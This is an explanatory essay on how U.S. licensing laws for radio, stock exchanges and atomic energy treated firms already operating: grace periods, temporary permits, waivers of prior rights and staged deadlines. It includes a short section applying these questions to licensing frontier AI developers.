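# Imposing new licensing regimes on industries already in operation

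## What a new licensing law must decide about firms already at work

Under a licensing regime, nobody may carry on a certain activity without the government's permission. An agency grants licenses, attaches conditions to them and can revoke them. Governments in the United States license doctors, banks, broadcasters and nuclear reactors this way. Legislatures seldom license an activity before somebody is doing it, so a new regime usually applies to incumbents, firms that already have customers, equipment and contracts. Drafters have to provide for these firms, because a bare ban on unlicensed operation would make them all lawbreakers on the day it took effect.

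Congress has dealt with this problem several times, and three statutes contain most of the available methods: the Radio Act of 1927, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The problem now arises with artificial intelligence, because the companies a legislature might want to license are already training and selling the most capable systems.

### Licenses, registrations and charters

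A license is a government permission without which an activity is unlawful, and the government can attach conditions to it, such as inspection. Registration is a filing that a firm must make before it may operate. In principle, a licensing agency judges applicants, while a registrar only records them, but statutes do not always use the terms this way. The U.S. radio law of 1912 made it a misdemeanor to transmit without a license from the secretary of commerce. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, an appeals court held in 1923 that the secretary had to license anyone who met the statutory requirements, and a district court held three years later that he could add no conditions of his own. After these rulings, the license was in effect a registration. The *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* required stock exchanges only to "register", but this registration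 worked as a license because the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could refuse it after a hearing, suspend it for up to a year, or withdraw it.

The name of an authorization matters little in U.S. federal administrative law. The *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "license" to include permits, certificates, registrations, charters and even statutory exemptions. An incumbent operating under an exemption may therefore already hold a kind of license.

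A license can also take effect without an application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Types of licenses* distinguishes a specific license, which goes to a named person who has applied for it, from a general license, which takes effect by regulation for everyone who carries out the activity described and sometimes requires them to register. A general license would be an easy way to keep a whole industry lawful while an agency called in individual applications.

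A corporate charter creates a company that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, but it doesn't give the company permission to enter a particular trade. American states grant one to almost anyone who files the papers and pays the fee. National banks are an exception, because their federal charter also permits them to do banking. In the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, Congress forbade unlicensed transmission by any "person, firm, company, or corporation", so a chartered broadcaster needed a license just as a hobbyist did.

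Much of the practical value of a license lies in inspection, because a firm can hardly refuse to admit inspectors when its license requires it to. All three statutes used this leverage. The radio provisions in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* required the secretary of commerce to check every transmitter against its license. The 1934 Act let the SEC examine the records of exchanges and their members. The Atomic Energy Act, which the U.S. Congress passed as *Public Law 703* (1954), let the Atomic Energy Commission inspect licensed activities and revoke a license because of what it found.

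A legislature can order inspections without requiring licenses, and fine firms that refuse. It can also require inspections through contracts, as Congress did in 1954 for the companies that ran the government's nuclear plants. A license mainly adds leverage, because the firm can lose its right to operate and must satisfy the agency before it starts, rather than the agency having to prove a violation later.

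Licensing also forces existing firms to disclose how they operate. The chairman of the Federal Radio Commission (1927), the agency that Congress created to run the new radio system, complained that the old license applications did not show what power a station actually used, or in some cases whether it was operating at all. The Commission got accurate information only from its field supervisors and the sworn statements in the new applications.

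### Devices for handling incumbents

A grandfather clause exempts incumbents, or assets they already have, from all or part of a new rule, either temporarily or permanently. The name comes from voting laws that Southern states passed in the decades after the Civil War. These laws imposed literacy tests and similar hurdles but exempted men who could vote before 1866 or 1867, and their descendants. Almost no Black Southerners qualified for the exemption, and the Supreme Court struck down one such clause in 1915. In regulation, the term now covers any exemption for what already exists. The 1934 Act had one for stocks that an exchange traded without a formal listing. If the exchange had admitted a stock before March 1, 1934, the SEC could let it continue trading that stock until June 1, 1936.

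A transition period is the time between a law's enactment and the date by which incumbents must fully comply. It delays the rule for incumbents, whereas a permanent grandfather clause exempts them from it. A grandfather clause with an end date, like the 1934 clause, is hard to distinguish from a transition period.

A temporary license lets an existing firm operate legally while the regulator decides on its application. Unlike a pause in enforcement, it can set conditions on how the firm operates. In 1927, Congress first gave radio stations with old licenses a sixty-day pause in penalties. The Federal Radio Commission then issued temporary permits that set each station's frequency and maximum power.

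Some incumbents will argue that they have a vested right, meaning a legal interest already acquired, which a later law may be unable to remove without compensation or fair procedure. A waiver of prior rights is meant to prevent this argument by having applicants give up any claim based on their use of a resource before the law. Congress required one from radio applicants in a stopgap resolution of December 1926, and again in the Radio Act two months later. Stock exchanges had to sign an agreement to comply with the 1934 Act, but Congress provided that signing waived no constitutional right and no right to contest the SEC's rules. Congress probably treated the two industries differently because a broadcaster might claim to own a wavelength by having used it, while an exchange occupied nothing comparable.

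A backfit is a new safety requirement applied to a facility that already holds a license. The term is used in nuclear regulation, and the practice is based on a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 in which the U.S. Congress made the terms of every license subject to change by later statutes and rules. A backfit is nearly the opposite of a grandfather clause. Where the law allows backfits, regulators have to consider how to treat existing operations each time they write a new rule, long after the firms that were operating when licensing began have received their licenses.

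### The three statutes compared

| Statute | Year | Who was already operating | Main devices | First deadline for incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act | 1927 | 732 broadcasting stations, besides ship, amateur and other stations | Sixty days without penalties; temporary permits; waiver of prior rights | April 23, 1927, the last day without penalties |
| Securities Exchange Act | 1934 | Stock exchanges, their member brokers and the securities traded there | Staged effective dates; temporary registration of existing listings; a grandfather clause with an end date | October 1, 1934, when trading on an exchange neither registered nor exempt became unlawful |
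| Atomic Energy Act | 1954 | The federal government and its contractors | Continued government ownership; exclusion of contractors; licenses open to later change | None for the contractors, who needed no license for that work |

The atomic case is different because the government had owned most of the field. After the 1954 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission still owned all facilities for producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) except licensed plants and small research installations. The United States owned the material itself, whoever made it. In *Statement by the President*, President Eisenhower (1954) described the commercial provisions as a way of eventually relieving taxpayers of the enterprise's "enormous cost". Congress was opening the field to private firms, so it had few existing ones to bring under control. The Act is therefore weak evidence on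 how to license an industry already in operation, but better evidence on how to keep a license open to stricter terms later and on what a government can demand when it owns something the licensee needs.

### Five choices about incumbents

Drafters have to settle five things: the cutoff date that separates incumbents from newcomers, what incumbents may continue doing, for how long, on what conditions, and what happens when the period ends. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule covers all five. On November 30, 2007, the NRC began applying certain requirements to government agencies and Native American tribes that used radium-226 or radioactive material from particle accelerators. An agency or tribe that already had a license but needed an amendment to cover this material could continue the permitted uses until the NRC's final decision, provided it applied for the amendment by June 2, 2008.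 After that, the decision determined what it could do.

The cutoff date affects how firms behave while a law is pending. If the date lies in the future, firms have a reason to start operating before it so that they qualify for the exemption. Congress avoided this in 1934 by setting the cutoff for the unlisted stocks at March 1, three months before the Act became law on June 6. The drawback of a backdated cutoff is that it treats some firms that acted lawfully in between as newcomers. The Radio Act had no such cutoff, and its relief from penalties covered anyone with a license under the 1912 law. About 250 new stations had gone on the air after federal control lapsed in the summer of 1926, and a licensed station that had opened in January 1927 got the same sixty days as one from 1921. Those stations were exploiting a gap in the old law more than trying to beat a new one, but the regulator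 still had to deal with them.

Drafters must also say whether the law protects a firm, an activity or a particular asset. The choice matters as soon as the incumbent wants to grow. The 1934 exemption covered particular securities on a particular exchange and left the rest of the exchange's business under the new rules. In radio, some older stations had raised their power five- or tenfold during the months without control. Permission simply to carry on would have ratified those increases, which is one reason the maximum set by the temporary permits mattered.

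The period can end on a fixed date or when the regulator decides, as in the nuclear rule. A fixed date puts pressure on the regulator as well as the firms. Twenty of the Radio Act's sixty days had passed before the Federal Radio Commission first met, and it had so little money that it borrowed rooms from the Department of Commerce. An open-ended period removes that pressure on the agency, but an incumbent benefits from every month the decision takes. Congress limited the delay in 1934 by giving the SEC thirty days to grant or deny an exchange's registration, unless the exchange agreed to wait longer or withdrew its application.

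The lightest condition for letting an incumbent operate before it has a full license is a timely application, which at least tells the agency which firms exist. Heavier conditions include sworn disclosure, inspection, a waiver of prior rights and limits on expansion. An agency has good reason to require inspection at this stage, and not only for the full license, because the incumbent is already operating and the agency knows least about it at the start.

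When the period ends, the incumbent may get a full license or a narrower one, or it may have to stop operating. Stopping is a problem if customers depend on the service. Under the 1954 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission could revoke a plant's license and then, if the public needed the plant, take it over and run it, paying just compensation for its use. The Radio Act gave regulators no similar power to buy out surplus stations, but it did provide that a license created no right to operate beyond its term.

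### What an AI developer already has in hand

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and laws often define it by the amount of computation used to train it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides development into three stages, any of which could require a license: assembling thousands of specialized chips in a data center, training the model, and deploying it. Different companies can carry out these stages, because many developers rent their computing power. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would hold separate licenses for training and deployment. Smith also considers requiring a license only for deployment and basing it on how safely the developer trained the model. For a model trained before the law took effect, the license would then depend on work the developer could not redo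 without training the model again.

When a licensing law takes effect, a developer may already have models at several stages. Its released models run on computers that it owns or rents, and customers reach them through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can still change them or switch them off. It may also have unreleased models that only its own staff use, for writing code or doing research, and training runs in progress that each take weeks or months to produce a new model. Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, have published their models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that define a model. Anyone can download and modify such a model, as Smith points out, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

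## How the Radio Act of 1927 ended existing licenses and reissued them

### The breakdown of 1926

The licenses that American broadcasters held when Congress passed the Radio Act had already lost most of their force. The Zenith Radio Corporation, which had a station at Mount Prospect, Illinois, near Chicago, held one that ran for three months. It allowed Zenith to broadcast on a wavelength of 332.4 meters for two hours on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith moved to 329.5 meters, a wavelength reserved for Canadian stations, and broadcast outside its hours. The government prosecuted Zenith under the 1912 radio law.

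Judge Wilkerson (1926) found for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*. He reasoned that Congress had written the operating rules into the 1912 law itself and had given the secretary of commerce no power to add to them. Reading the law to let the secretary divide hours between Zenith and General Electric would raise a constitutional doubt, because Congress had given him no standard for doing so, and a court should avoid such a reading. Because the case was criminal, Zenith also got the benefit of any ambiguity. Zenith's license also allowed officials to inspect the station at any reasonable time and barred the company from altering its apparatus without approval. Wilkerson did not rule on these terms, but after his decision the Department of Commerce could hardly be confident of enforcing them.

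On July 8, 1926, the Attorney General advised that the Secretary of Commerce could not assign wavelengths, refuse licenses, or limit a station's power or hours. In August, established stations began leaving their channels for better ones, and roughly 250 new stations added to the interference. According to the Federal Radio Commission's first annual report, stations in the same city needed 50 kilocycles (now called kilohertz) between them, but the gaps shrank to 20, 10, and in places 2. When the Radio Act took effect, 129 stations were operating between the regular channels and interfering with those on both sides. Forty-one stations, possibly including some of the 129, were on or too near the six channels reserved for Canada.

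According to the Federal Radio Commission's second annual report (1928), WCRW, a new station in Chicago, received its license in mid-August 1926 and took a frequency that a Minneapolis station was already using. Two or three weeks later, it moved to a Canadian frequency.

With no regulator able to protect them, broadcasters sued each other. According to Moultry's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Chicago Tribune's station had begun using 302.8 meters in December 1925 and had an audience of more than 500,000. About a year later, the Oak Leaves station moved to within 50 kilocycles of the Tribune's frequency, and the Tribune asked an Illinois court to stop the interference. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first and for a long time, that it had spent money on the station,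 and that listeners knew where on the dial to find it. The court sided with the Tribune and held that prior use could create a superior right to a frequency. By February 1927, Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927) was reporting various decisions that upheld priority rights to wavelengths, many of them from Chicago.

A right that holds against a rival station does not automatically hold against the government. Still, if first use had given the Tribune something like property in 302.8 meters, a new regulator might have to compensate it for moving its station to another wavelength, and several hundred other stations could make the same argument.

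### Removing the claim before granting the license

Congress dealt with this risk before it had agreed on a full statute. Its joint resolution of December 8, 1926, which the U.S. Code reprints in *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, limited new and renewed broadcasting licenses to 90 days and other radio licenses to two years. It also barred the government from granting or renewing any license until the applicant had waived in writing any right "as against the United States" to a wavelength based on earlier use or an earlier license.

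The 90-day limit changed little by itself, since broadcasters' licenses already ran for three months. Combined with the waiver, it meant that nearly every broadcaster would have to renew within three months and sign the waiver to do so. Congress did not need to cancel any licenses, because the license of a station that refused to sign would expire. The Radio Act repealed the resolution after only 77 days, so a station that had renewed in the first week of December could in principle have missed the waiver. The Federal Radio Commission nevertheless maintained that every applicant with a license from before the Act had signed.

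The Act repeated the point in several places. Section 1 provided for the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof", and only for limited periods. Section 5 required every applicant to sign a new waiver of any claim to a frequency, "as against the regulatory power of the United States", that was based on previous use. The Federal Radio Commission described the 1926 waiver as much broader than this one but did not explain the difference. The wording suggests that a broadcaster that had signed only the second waiver could not resist being moved but might still have asked for compensation. Neither waiver covered claims against other broadcasters, so the Tribune could presumably sign both and keep its court order against Oak Leaves, at least until the regulator reassigned their channels.

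Other sections closed routes by which an incumbent might have kept its old position:

- Section 39 repealed the 1912 law but preserved rights that had accrued under it, as repealing statutes commonly do. An incumbent might have argued that its old license was one of those rights. Congress therefore added that nothing in the section authorized anyone to go on transmitting without a license under the new Act.
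- Section 21 required a construction permit for any station whose construction "is begun or is continued" after the Act took effect. A half-built broadcasting station therefore counted as a newcomer, however much its owner had spent.
- Section 12 made transfers of a license subject to the regulator's written consent. In May 1927 the Commission used this power to require anyone buying a station to apply for a new license, so an incumbent could not simply sell its place on the dial.

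The Act also gave the new Federal Radio Commission power over frequencies, hours and wattage, and a standard for using that power, "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Wilkerson had found that the 1912 law gave the secretary of commerce neither. The standard was loose, and broadcasters soon attacked it for that reason.

Section 40 suspended penalties for incumbents for sixty days. After that, unlicensed operation carried a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Congress did not confirm any incumbent's frequency, power or hours in the meantime.

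### Temporary permits

The five members of the Federal Radio Commission first met on March 15, 1927, and began by postponing most of their work so they could concentrate on broadcasting, where the interference was. General Order No. 1, issued that day, extended all amateur and ship licenses until further notice. Two weeks later, General Order No. 3 did the same for coastal, point-to-point, technical, training and experimental stations. Nobody in these groups had to apply for anything.

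These blanket extensions lasted far longer than the sixty days in the Act. The Federal Radio Commission did not set an expiry date for them or ask for applications until March 1928, and it then postponed the date twice, to the end of December 1928. The Commission acknowledged that it had adopted virtually no general rules for these services before the late spring of that year. Most incumbents in radio therefore operated under their old terms for the first year of the new regime. This was tolerable because relatively few people were complaining about them. It also shows how easily a temporary extension runs past its deadline when the agency is busy with something else.

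Broadcasting was much harder, with 732 stations for 89 channels, or about eight per channel. The Federal Radio Commission could have added channels by widening the broadcast band, but representatives of radio science and industry unanimously opposed this at public hearings in late March, and the commission decided against it in April because it would inconvenience listeners. It also kept channels 10 kilocycles apart after expert witnesses resisted a proposal to reduce the separation to 7. These were reasonable engineering decisions, but they fixed the number of channels, so any later improvement for one station had to come at the expense of another.

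In General Order No. 5, of April 5, the Commission explained what would happen when the sixty days ran out. It would issue a temporary permit to each broadcaster that held a license or extension from the secretary of commerce and whose application under the new Act had reached the Commission by April 24. The permit was valid only until the Commission acted on the application, and the Commission could withdraw it. Anyone broadcasting after April 24 without a permit or a new license would be breaking the law.

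The Commission used the permits to change some stations' frequencies and power limits before it had decided whether any particular station deserved a license. It issued no permits for frequencies between the regular channels, so all 129 stations operating there had to move, and it expected them to do so within a week or ten days. Many moved to emptier parts of the band because the nearest regular channel was already crowded. The Commission also removed all 41 stations from the Canadian channels. In some cases, especially in crowded residential districts, it set a station's maximum power well below what the station had been using.

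The Federal Radio Commission did not try to shut any station down, and its first annual report gives some of the reasons. The Commission could not buy out surplus stations. Nobody knew how courts would interpret the untested statute, and the Commission wanted to avoid "any unconstitutional exercise of arbitrary authority". It also had a small office staff and very little information. Temporary permits let it correct the worst interference without closing stations, the action they would most likely challenge in court.

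### The first licenses

The Commission announced a complete new allocation on May 24. Almost every station received a new frequency, so listeners had to relearn where to find stations on the dial. Stations in the same area were now at least 50 kilocycles apart. Many stations had to share a channel by broadcasting at different hours. The new licenses ran for sixty days and were to start on June 1, but the Commission postponed the start to June 15 to give stations time to change their equipment, and extended the temporary permits until then.

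A dissatisfied broadcaster could ask for a hearing, but until the decision it could operate only on the terms of its new license. Otherwise, a station could have kept its old frequency for months by objecting. Because the Commission had no spare channels, it also told anyone who wanted a better frequency or more power to show which other station should give way.

By June 30 the Federal Radio Commission had held 16 hearings, and its report lists the results of 15. In those cases, the Commission rejected eleven applicants outright. The first was WJAZ, the Zenith station at Mount Prospect, which had asked to move from 1,140 to 770 kilocycles. The other four succeeded wholly or in part. A New York station got the frequency it wanted, a Charlotte station got more power but only in the daytime, a Scranton station got half of what it asked for, and a Long Island station had asked only to stay where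 it was. A few other broadcasters went straight to court, and two soon dropped their suits.

So few challenges from more than 700 reassigned stations suggest that incumbents will accept a lot if they can stay in business. But keeping them on the air meant that the interference continued. When it announced the licenses, the Federal Radio Commission admitted that no allocation could end interference unless it eliminated "at least 400 broadcasting stations" at the outset, more than half of the total.

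The new allocation reduced interference between stations in the big cities, but it did little about heterodyne interference, the whistle that results when two stations transmit on the same channel. The whistle carries much farther than either station's program, so a small station serving one town can spoil reception of another station for distant listeners. The Federal Radio Commission received a deluge of complaints and conceded that the whistles were ruining reception in rural areas. In November 1927 it ordered stations off a block of 25 channels in the middle of the band, or made them share time there, to keep those channels free of whistles.

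The Commission kept renewing or extending the sixty-day licenses, often by a month at a time, until November 11, 1928. The number of stations barely changed under these short licenses, going from 698 on July 1, 1927, to about 695 a year later. Some 47 stations had given up their licenses voluntarily since March 1927, and the Commission had allowed 32 new ones, mostly in the South.

The Commission had time to collect evidence. For the renewals due by January 15, 1928, it used a longer form with questions about a station's programs, advertising and network links. It also had reports from field supervisors and many letters from listeners. By the spring of 1928 it knew much more about its licensees than when it first licensed them.

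### The sorting of 1928

On March 28, 1928, Congress passed the Davis Amendment, which entitled each of the country's five radio zones to an equal share of licenses, frequencies, hours and power. Each zone's share was to be divided among its states in proportion to population. The fourth zone, in the upper Midwest, had 206 stations and the southern zone had 116, so the Commission could no longer avoid deciding which stations should lose out.

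On May 25 it issued General Order No. 32. This told 164 stations that the Commission was not satisfied that renewing their licenses would serve the public interest, and that they would have to show otherwise at hearings in Washington starting on July 9. The fourth zone accounted for 91 of them, including 38 of the 59 stations in Illinois. None was in the southern zone. About 110 stations appeared at the hearings and another 14 or so submitted affidavits. The Federal Radio Commission reported these outcomes:

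| Outcome under General Order No. 32 | Stations |
|---|---|
| No adverse action | 81 |
| Power reduced | 12 |
| Placed on probation | 4 |
| Kept after consolidation with another station | 5 |
| Deleted by decision of the Commission | 26 |
| Deleted because the station defaulted | 32 |
| Deleted because the owner surrendered the license | 4 |
| **Total** | **164** |

Half of the stations were left unchanged, though the Commission could still change their frequencies or hours in the next reallocation. Of the 62 that disappeared, 36 had surrendered or defaulted, so the Commission never had to rule on a contested case for them. This was largely because the burden of proof fell on the stations. To revoke a license before it expired, the Act required the Commission to state a cause and give thirty days' notice, and a request for a hearing suspended the order. But when a license was about to expire,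 the station had to prove that it deserved another one, and it would not get one if it did not respond.

Broadcasters objected that the Federal Radio Commission was taking their property and had not told them what they were charged with. In a statement of September 1, 1928, the Commission answered that a station kept its transmitter and studio and lost only the privilege of using them, which it had never had except under a federal license. The Commission said that applicants had repeatedly applied for short licenses and could not now claim that one of them had given them a permanent right. Even if a property right in the ether were possible, it argued, the applicants had signed it away, most of them twice. It said it had no charges to specify because the burden was on the applicant. It added that its earlier renewals were not findings that a station was serving the public, since it had licensed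 everyone for a short time in order to find out.

This last argument is stronger for 1927 than for 1928, because by 1928 some stations had held half a dozen renewals and extensions. But it does show why the Commission used temporary licenses. If it had issued three-year licenses in June 1927, as the Act allowed, it would have had to keep nearly all of these stations until 1930 or prove a violation against each one.

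The Federal Radio Commission also counted stations' conduct during the breakdown against them. When it explained its decisions in 1928, it noted that WCRW had appeared in the chaotic period and taken other stations' frequencies. It cut WCRW's power from 500 to 100 watts, mainly because the station mostly played phonograph records and advertisements. It deleted KWUC in Iowa and cited against it a jump from 50 to 1,500 watts after government control broke down. This approach let the Commission consider opportunism case by case, without a cutoff date in the statute that would have treated every newcomer alike.

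General Order No. 40 followed on August 30, 1928, and rearranged the remaining stations. The order, printed for broadcasters in the Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928), set the limits of the band and a 10-kilocycle separation between channels, and divided up the 90 channels not reserved for Canada. The Commission cleared 40 of these, eight in each zone, for powerful stations that distant and rural listeners could hear without interference. Two or three stations of up to 1,000 watts would usually share each of another 35 channels. The remaining 15 went to smaller and medium-sized stations, including local ones.

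Stations learned their new assignments on September 10 and had until November 11 to adjust their equipment and test it after midnight. Ira Robinson, one of the five commissioners, voted against the plan. He thought the Davis Amendment called for gradual change as applications came in, and that some stations were getting too much power. The new licenses ran only to January 31, 1929. In 1931 the Federal Radio Commission (1931) considered the field more stable, but it lengthened the term only from three months to six.

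No official count exists for the weeks just after the reallocation, but subtracting the 62 deletions and the portable stations that the Commission had closed that July from the June 1928 total leaves somewhat more than 620 broadcasting stations. In June 1933 the Federal Radio Commission (1933) counted 599, which was 133, or 18 percent, fewer than six years earlier. That drop is a third of the 400 stations that the Commission had said at the outset would have to go. The Commission reduced interference mostly by other means, such as lower power, shared hours, daytime-only licenses and cleared channels. An incumbent was much more likely to end up with a more restricted license than with none.

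### Who lost

Outside the northeastern zone, sixteen of the stations that had to justify themselves under General Order No. 32 belonged to schools, colleges or a school board. At least eleven of these, or about 69 percent, lost their licenses, compared with 38 percent of all the stations subject to the order. Those that lost their licenses included the University of Utah, Knox College and Lombard College in Illinois, Penn College and Morningside College in Iowa, the Omaha Board of Education, and a high school in Petoskey, Michigan.

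Nine of the eleven schools lost by default. The Federal Radio Commission did not say why they stayed away. Some may have already stopped broadcasting, and others may have decided that a trip to Washington in July was not worth the money for a small station. The Commission remarked that in many cases the hearings had involved "considerable expense and effort". Requiring every incumbent to prove its worth in person is easier on a company with a lawyer than on a college. The two remaining schools had weak cases on other grounds. Western Union College had raised the power of its station, KWUC, thirtyfold. The Principia in St. Louis was not using its transmitter and wanted only to keep the license.

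The Commission renewed the licenses of other nonprofit stations, including those of several churches, Carthage College, and a junior high school in Norfolk, Virginia, which aired programs by the city's high school clubs. It also renewed the license of WEVD in New York, which broadcast the Socialist Party's views, although it made clear that some commissioners disliked the station's programs.

Small broadcasters charged at the hearings that the Commission was prejudiced against them. Historians have since argued more broadly that the whole process gave the best frequencies to large commercial stations. A fair amount of evidence supports this. The Commission said openly that some channels should go to stations "so equipped and financed" as to serve a large territory well. It counted financial responsibility in an applicant's favor. In cities with the talent to produce original programs, it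 preferred them to phonograph records, which cost less. Network affiliates ended up with 21 of 24 early clear-channel stations.

The Federal Radio Commission called the charge of prejudice "totally unfounded" and pointed to the many small stations it had renewed. The largest station it deleted, WMBB-WOK near Chicago, had a license for 5,000 watts. The Commission also made the owners of the Tribune's station, WGN, fold two other licenses into that one. Nor did the reallocation always favor large stations. General Electric appealed after the Commission refused to renew its Schenectady station's license for 50 kilowatts and unlimited hours, and the court decided the case in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (Martin, 1929). The Commission said that it had chosen stations for their history, popularity and quality of equipment, and that many had joined a network only afterwards.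 It gave one example, a station in Superior, Wisconsin. If that pattern was common, the count of affiliates partly reflects the networks' interest in stations that already had good channels.

The engineering case for cleared channels is good. Two stations on the same channel spoil each other's reception over a much wider area than either can serve, so only a strong station with a channel to itself could reach farms far from any city. A group made up largely of radio engineers was asked for advice in the spring of 1928 and drew up two sample plans. The engineers who met in April endorsed the one with 50 cleared channels. The Commission cleared only 40, so on this point it favored big stations less than its advisers did.

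The same argument does not justify the deletions, however. In defending General Order No. 32, the Federal Radio Commission said that the small stations, at their present number and if properly run, were not a serious engineering problem except in a few crowded areas. It had acted mainly because of listeners' complaints, careless operation, irregular schedules and the character of some licensees. Some of these reasons were clearly sound. An inspector could never pick up WTRL, a New Jersey station that kept its equipment in a room with dogs and storage batteries. But engineering could not determine whose programs deserved a channel, or which stations should have the cleared channels once they existed.

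Critics also attacked the Commission for being too generous to existing stations as a group. In 1928 the magazine Radio Broadcast accused most commissioners of lacking ability and courage, and of listening to politicians and individual broadcasters at the expense of the audience. It called General Order No. 32 the first drastic measure to reduce the number of stations. The Commission's treatment of newcomers supports this criticism. In April 1927, when the Commission was giving temporary permits to every licensed station that applied, Commissioner Henry Bellows said that it could offer "no present hope" to several hundred applicants who wanted to build new stations.

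Commercial ownership of stations was already growing before the Commission existed. After the Department of Commerce stopped issuing new broadcasting licenses in 1925, companies that wanted to broadcast bought existing stations, some of them from religious and educational institutions. The Commission probably did more to speed up this shift than to cause it. It made stations buy better equipment, keep regular schedules and defend their licenses every few months, and commercial stations could pay for this with advertising revenue.

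## How the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 registered exchanges and brokers by staged deadlines

Congress gave broadcasters one sixty-day grace period in 1927 and left the regulator to decide what followed. In the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, it wrote much more of the timetable into the statute, setting separate dates for exchanges, securities listed on them, securities traded there without a listing, and investors' existing loans for buying stock. It set no registration date for brokers working outside the exchanges, so the new SEC had to choose one.

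### The deadline of October 1, 1934

From October 1, 1934, no broker, dealer or exchange could use the mails or interstate commerce to trade on an exchange that was neither registered with the SEC nor exempt. (A broker trades for customers, and a dealer trades on its own account.) Because the ban covered brokers as well as exchanges, an exchange that refused to register would have exposed its members to prosecution. For a willful violation, a person could be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to two years, and an exchange could be fined up to $500,000. A party that broke the Act by carrying out a contract also lost its rights under that contract, even if it was a listing agreement made before 1934.

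Section 34 brought the Act into force in three steps. Other provisions, and one SEC rule, set the later dates:

| Date | What it meant for incumbents |
|---|---|
| June 6, 1934 | The Act became law; loans made before this date were exempt from the new credit limits |
| July 1, 1934 | The SEC's power to make rules took effect |
| September 1, 1934 | Exchanges could apply to register, and companies could apply to register their securities |
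| October 1, 1934 | Trading on an exchange neither registered nor exempt became unlawful; credit limits, reporting and record-keeping duties began |
| July 1, 1935 | Temporary registration of listed securities was due to end |
| January 1, 1936 | Registration of brokers and dealers outside the exchanges took effect, under an SEC rule |
| June 1, 1936 | Permission for existing unlisted trading was due to end |
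| July 1, 1937 | The exemption for old loans ended |

The filing provisions took effect before the ban because an exchange could not register until the SEC could accept its application. The one-month gap also matched the SEC's thirty-day limit for deciding on applications, so an exchange that filed on September 1 would know by October 1 whether it could stay open. An individual security's registration likewise took effect thirty days after the exchange told the SEC it had approved the security.

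The SEC needed the months before September to prepare. According to its first annual report (SEC, 1936), the President appointed the five commissioners on June 30, 1934, and they first met on July 2. In August they held hearings with the exchanges and issued rules and forms for temporary registration, so these were ready when the filing period opened.

Most of the Act's ban on market manipulation came into force in July, but it had little effect at first because it covered only securities registered on a national exchange, and none were registered until October.

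### Exchanges

An exchange applied by filing its constitution and rules, information about its organization and members, and an agreement to obey the Act and, as far as it could, make its members obey it. Its rules had to let it expel, suspend or discipline members for conduct "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade", and had to count a willful violation of the Act as such conduct. The SEC had to register the exchange if its organization enabled it to comply with the Act and its rules were fair and protected investors. The SEC could apply this test quickly because it relied mostly on documents, but an exchange with a poor record could in principle pass by rewriting its rules.

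SEC chairman Joseph P. Kennedy reported on November 9, 1934, that some 23 exchanges had registered, along with all the securities traded on them. The exchanges resisted much less than the utility holding companies, many of which refused to register under a similar law of 1935.

Small exchanges could apply for an exemption instead of registering. The SEC could grant one if an exchange did so little business that registration was impracticable and investors didn't need it. Nineteen exchanges applied. The SEC exempted all of them temporarily and then investigated them, sending staff to seven exchanges in the far West, four in the Middle West, three in the South and two in New England. Like radio's temporary permits, these exemptions let businesses keep operating during the review, but the SEC did not use them to change how the exchanges operated in the meantime.

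Some exchanges did not survive the investigation. The SEC (1934) reported on November 23 that it had denied the Boston Curb Exchange's application for exemption. Evidence at a hearing showed that people were using the exchange to distribute securities that Massachusetts had refused to register, and the exchange suspended operations before the hearing was over. The Hartford Stock Exchange withdrew its application while the SEC was investigating, leaving it with only the blanket exemption for all applicants, due to expire on December 1.

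Twenty-four exchanges applied to register and 19 applied for exemption. By June 30, 1935, 21 were registered with the SEC and 15 were temporarily exempt. The other seven applicants no longer traded securities as separate exchanges. The Los Angeles Curb Exchange had merged with the city's stock exchange, and the New York Produce Exchange had stopped trading securities. The other five had closed: the New York Mining Exchange, the California Stock Exchange, one exchange each in Boston and Hartford, and the Philippine Stock Exchange in Manila.

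In at least five of the seven cases, the exchange stopped trading securities during or after an SEC investigation. The SEC reported a refusal only for the Boston Curb Exchange, and that exchange also closed itself. More than half of the radio stations that lost their licenses under General Order No. 32 had likewise surrendered or defaulted. An incumbent with a weak case may prefer to withdraw, which spares the regulator a contested decision.

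The SEC also avoided gaps in an exchange's legal status. When exempt exchanges in Spokane and Chicago decided to register, the SEC extended each one's exemption until the day its registration began.

### Listed securities

From October 1, brokers also could not trade an unregistered security on a registered exchange, unless the security was exempt. To register a security, the company that issued it had to describe its business and finances, the pay of its directors and officers, and the holdings of anyone with more than 10 percent of a class of its stock, among other things. In September 1934 no company could complete a registration, because the SEC had not yet written the permanent forms. Without some relief, brokers would have had almost no corporate stocks or bonds to trade on the registered exchanges.

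Section 12(e) therefore let the SEC temporarily register already-listed securities without the usual disclosures, until July 1, 1935, at the latest. The SEC received applications for 2,910 stock issues, with more than two billion shares, and 1,968 bond issues with a face value of nearly $29 billion. These registrations took effect on October 1, the same day as the ban. About 100 securities that came later got provisional registrations, which expired 90 days after the SEC published the permanent form.

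The SEC approved its general form for corporations on December 20, 1934, after many meetings with exchanges, company officials and accountants. By the following July it had published eight more, for railroads, insurance companies, foreign governments and other special cases. The SEC thought every company should have at least 90 days to file, and some of these forms came out too late to allow that before the July 1 deadline. It therefore exempted all listed but unregistered securities for the first fifteen days of July, and certain types for longer.

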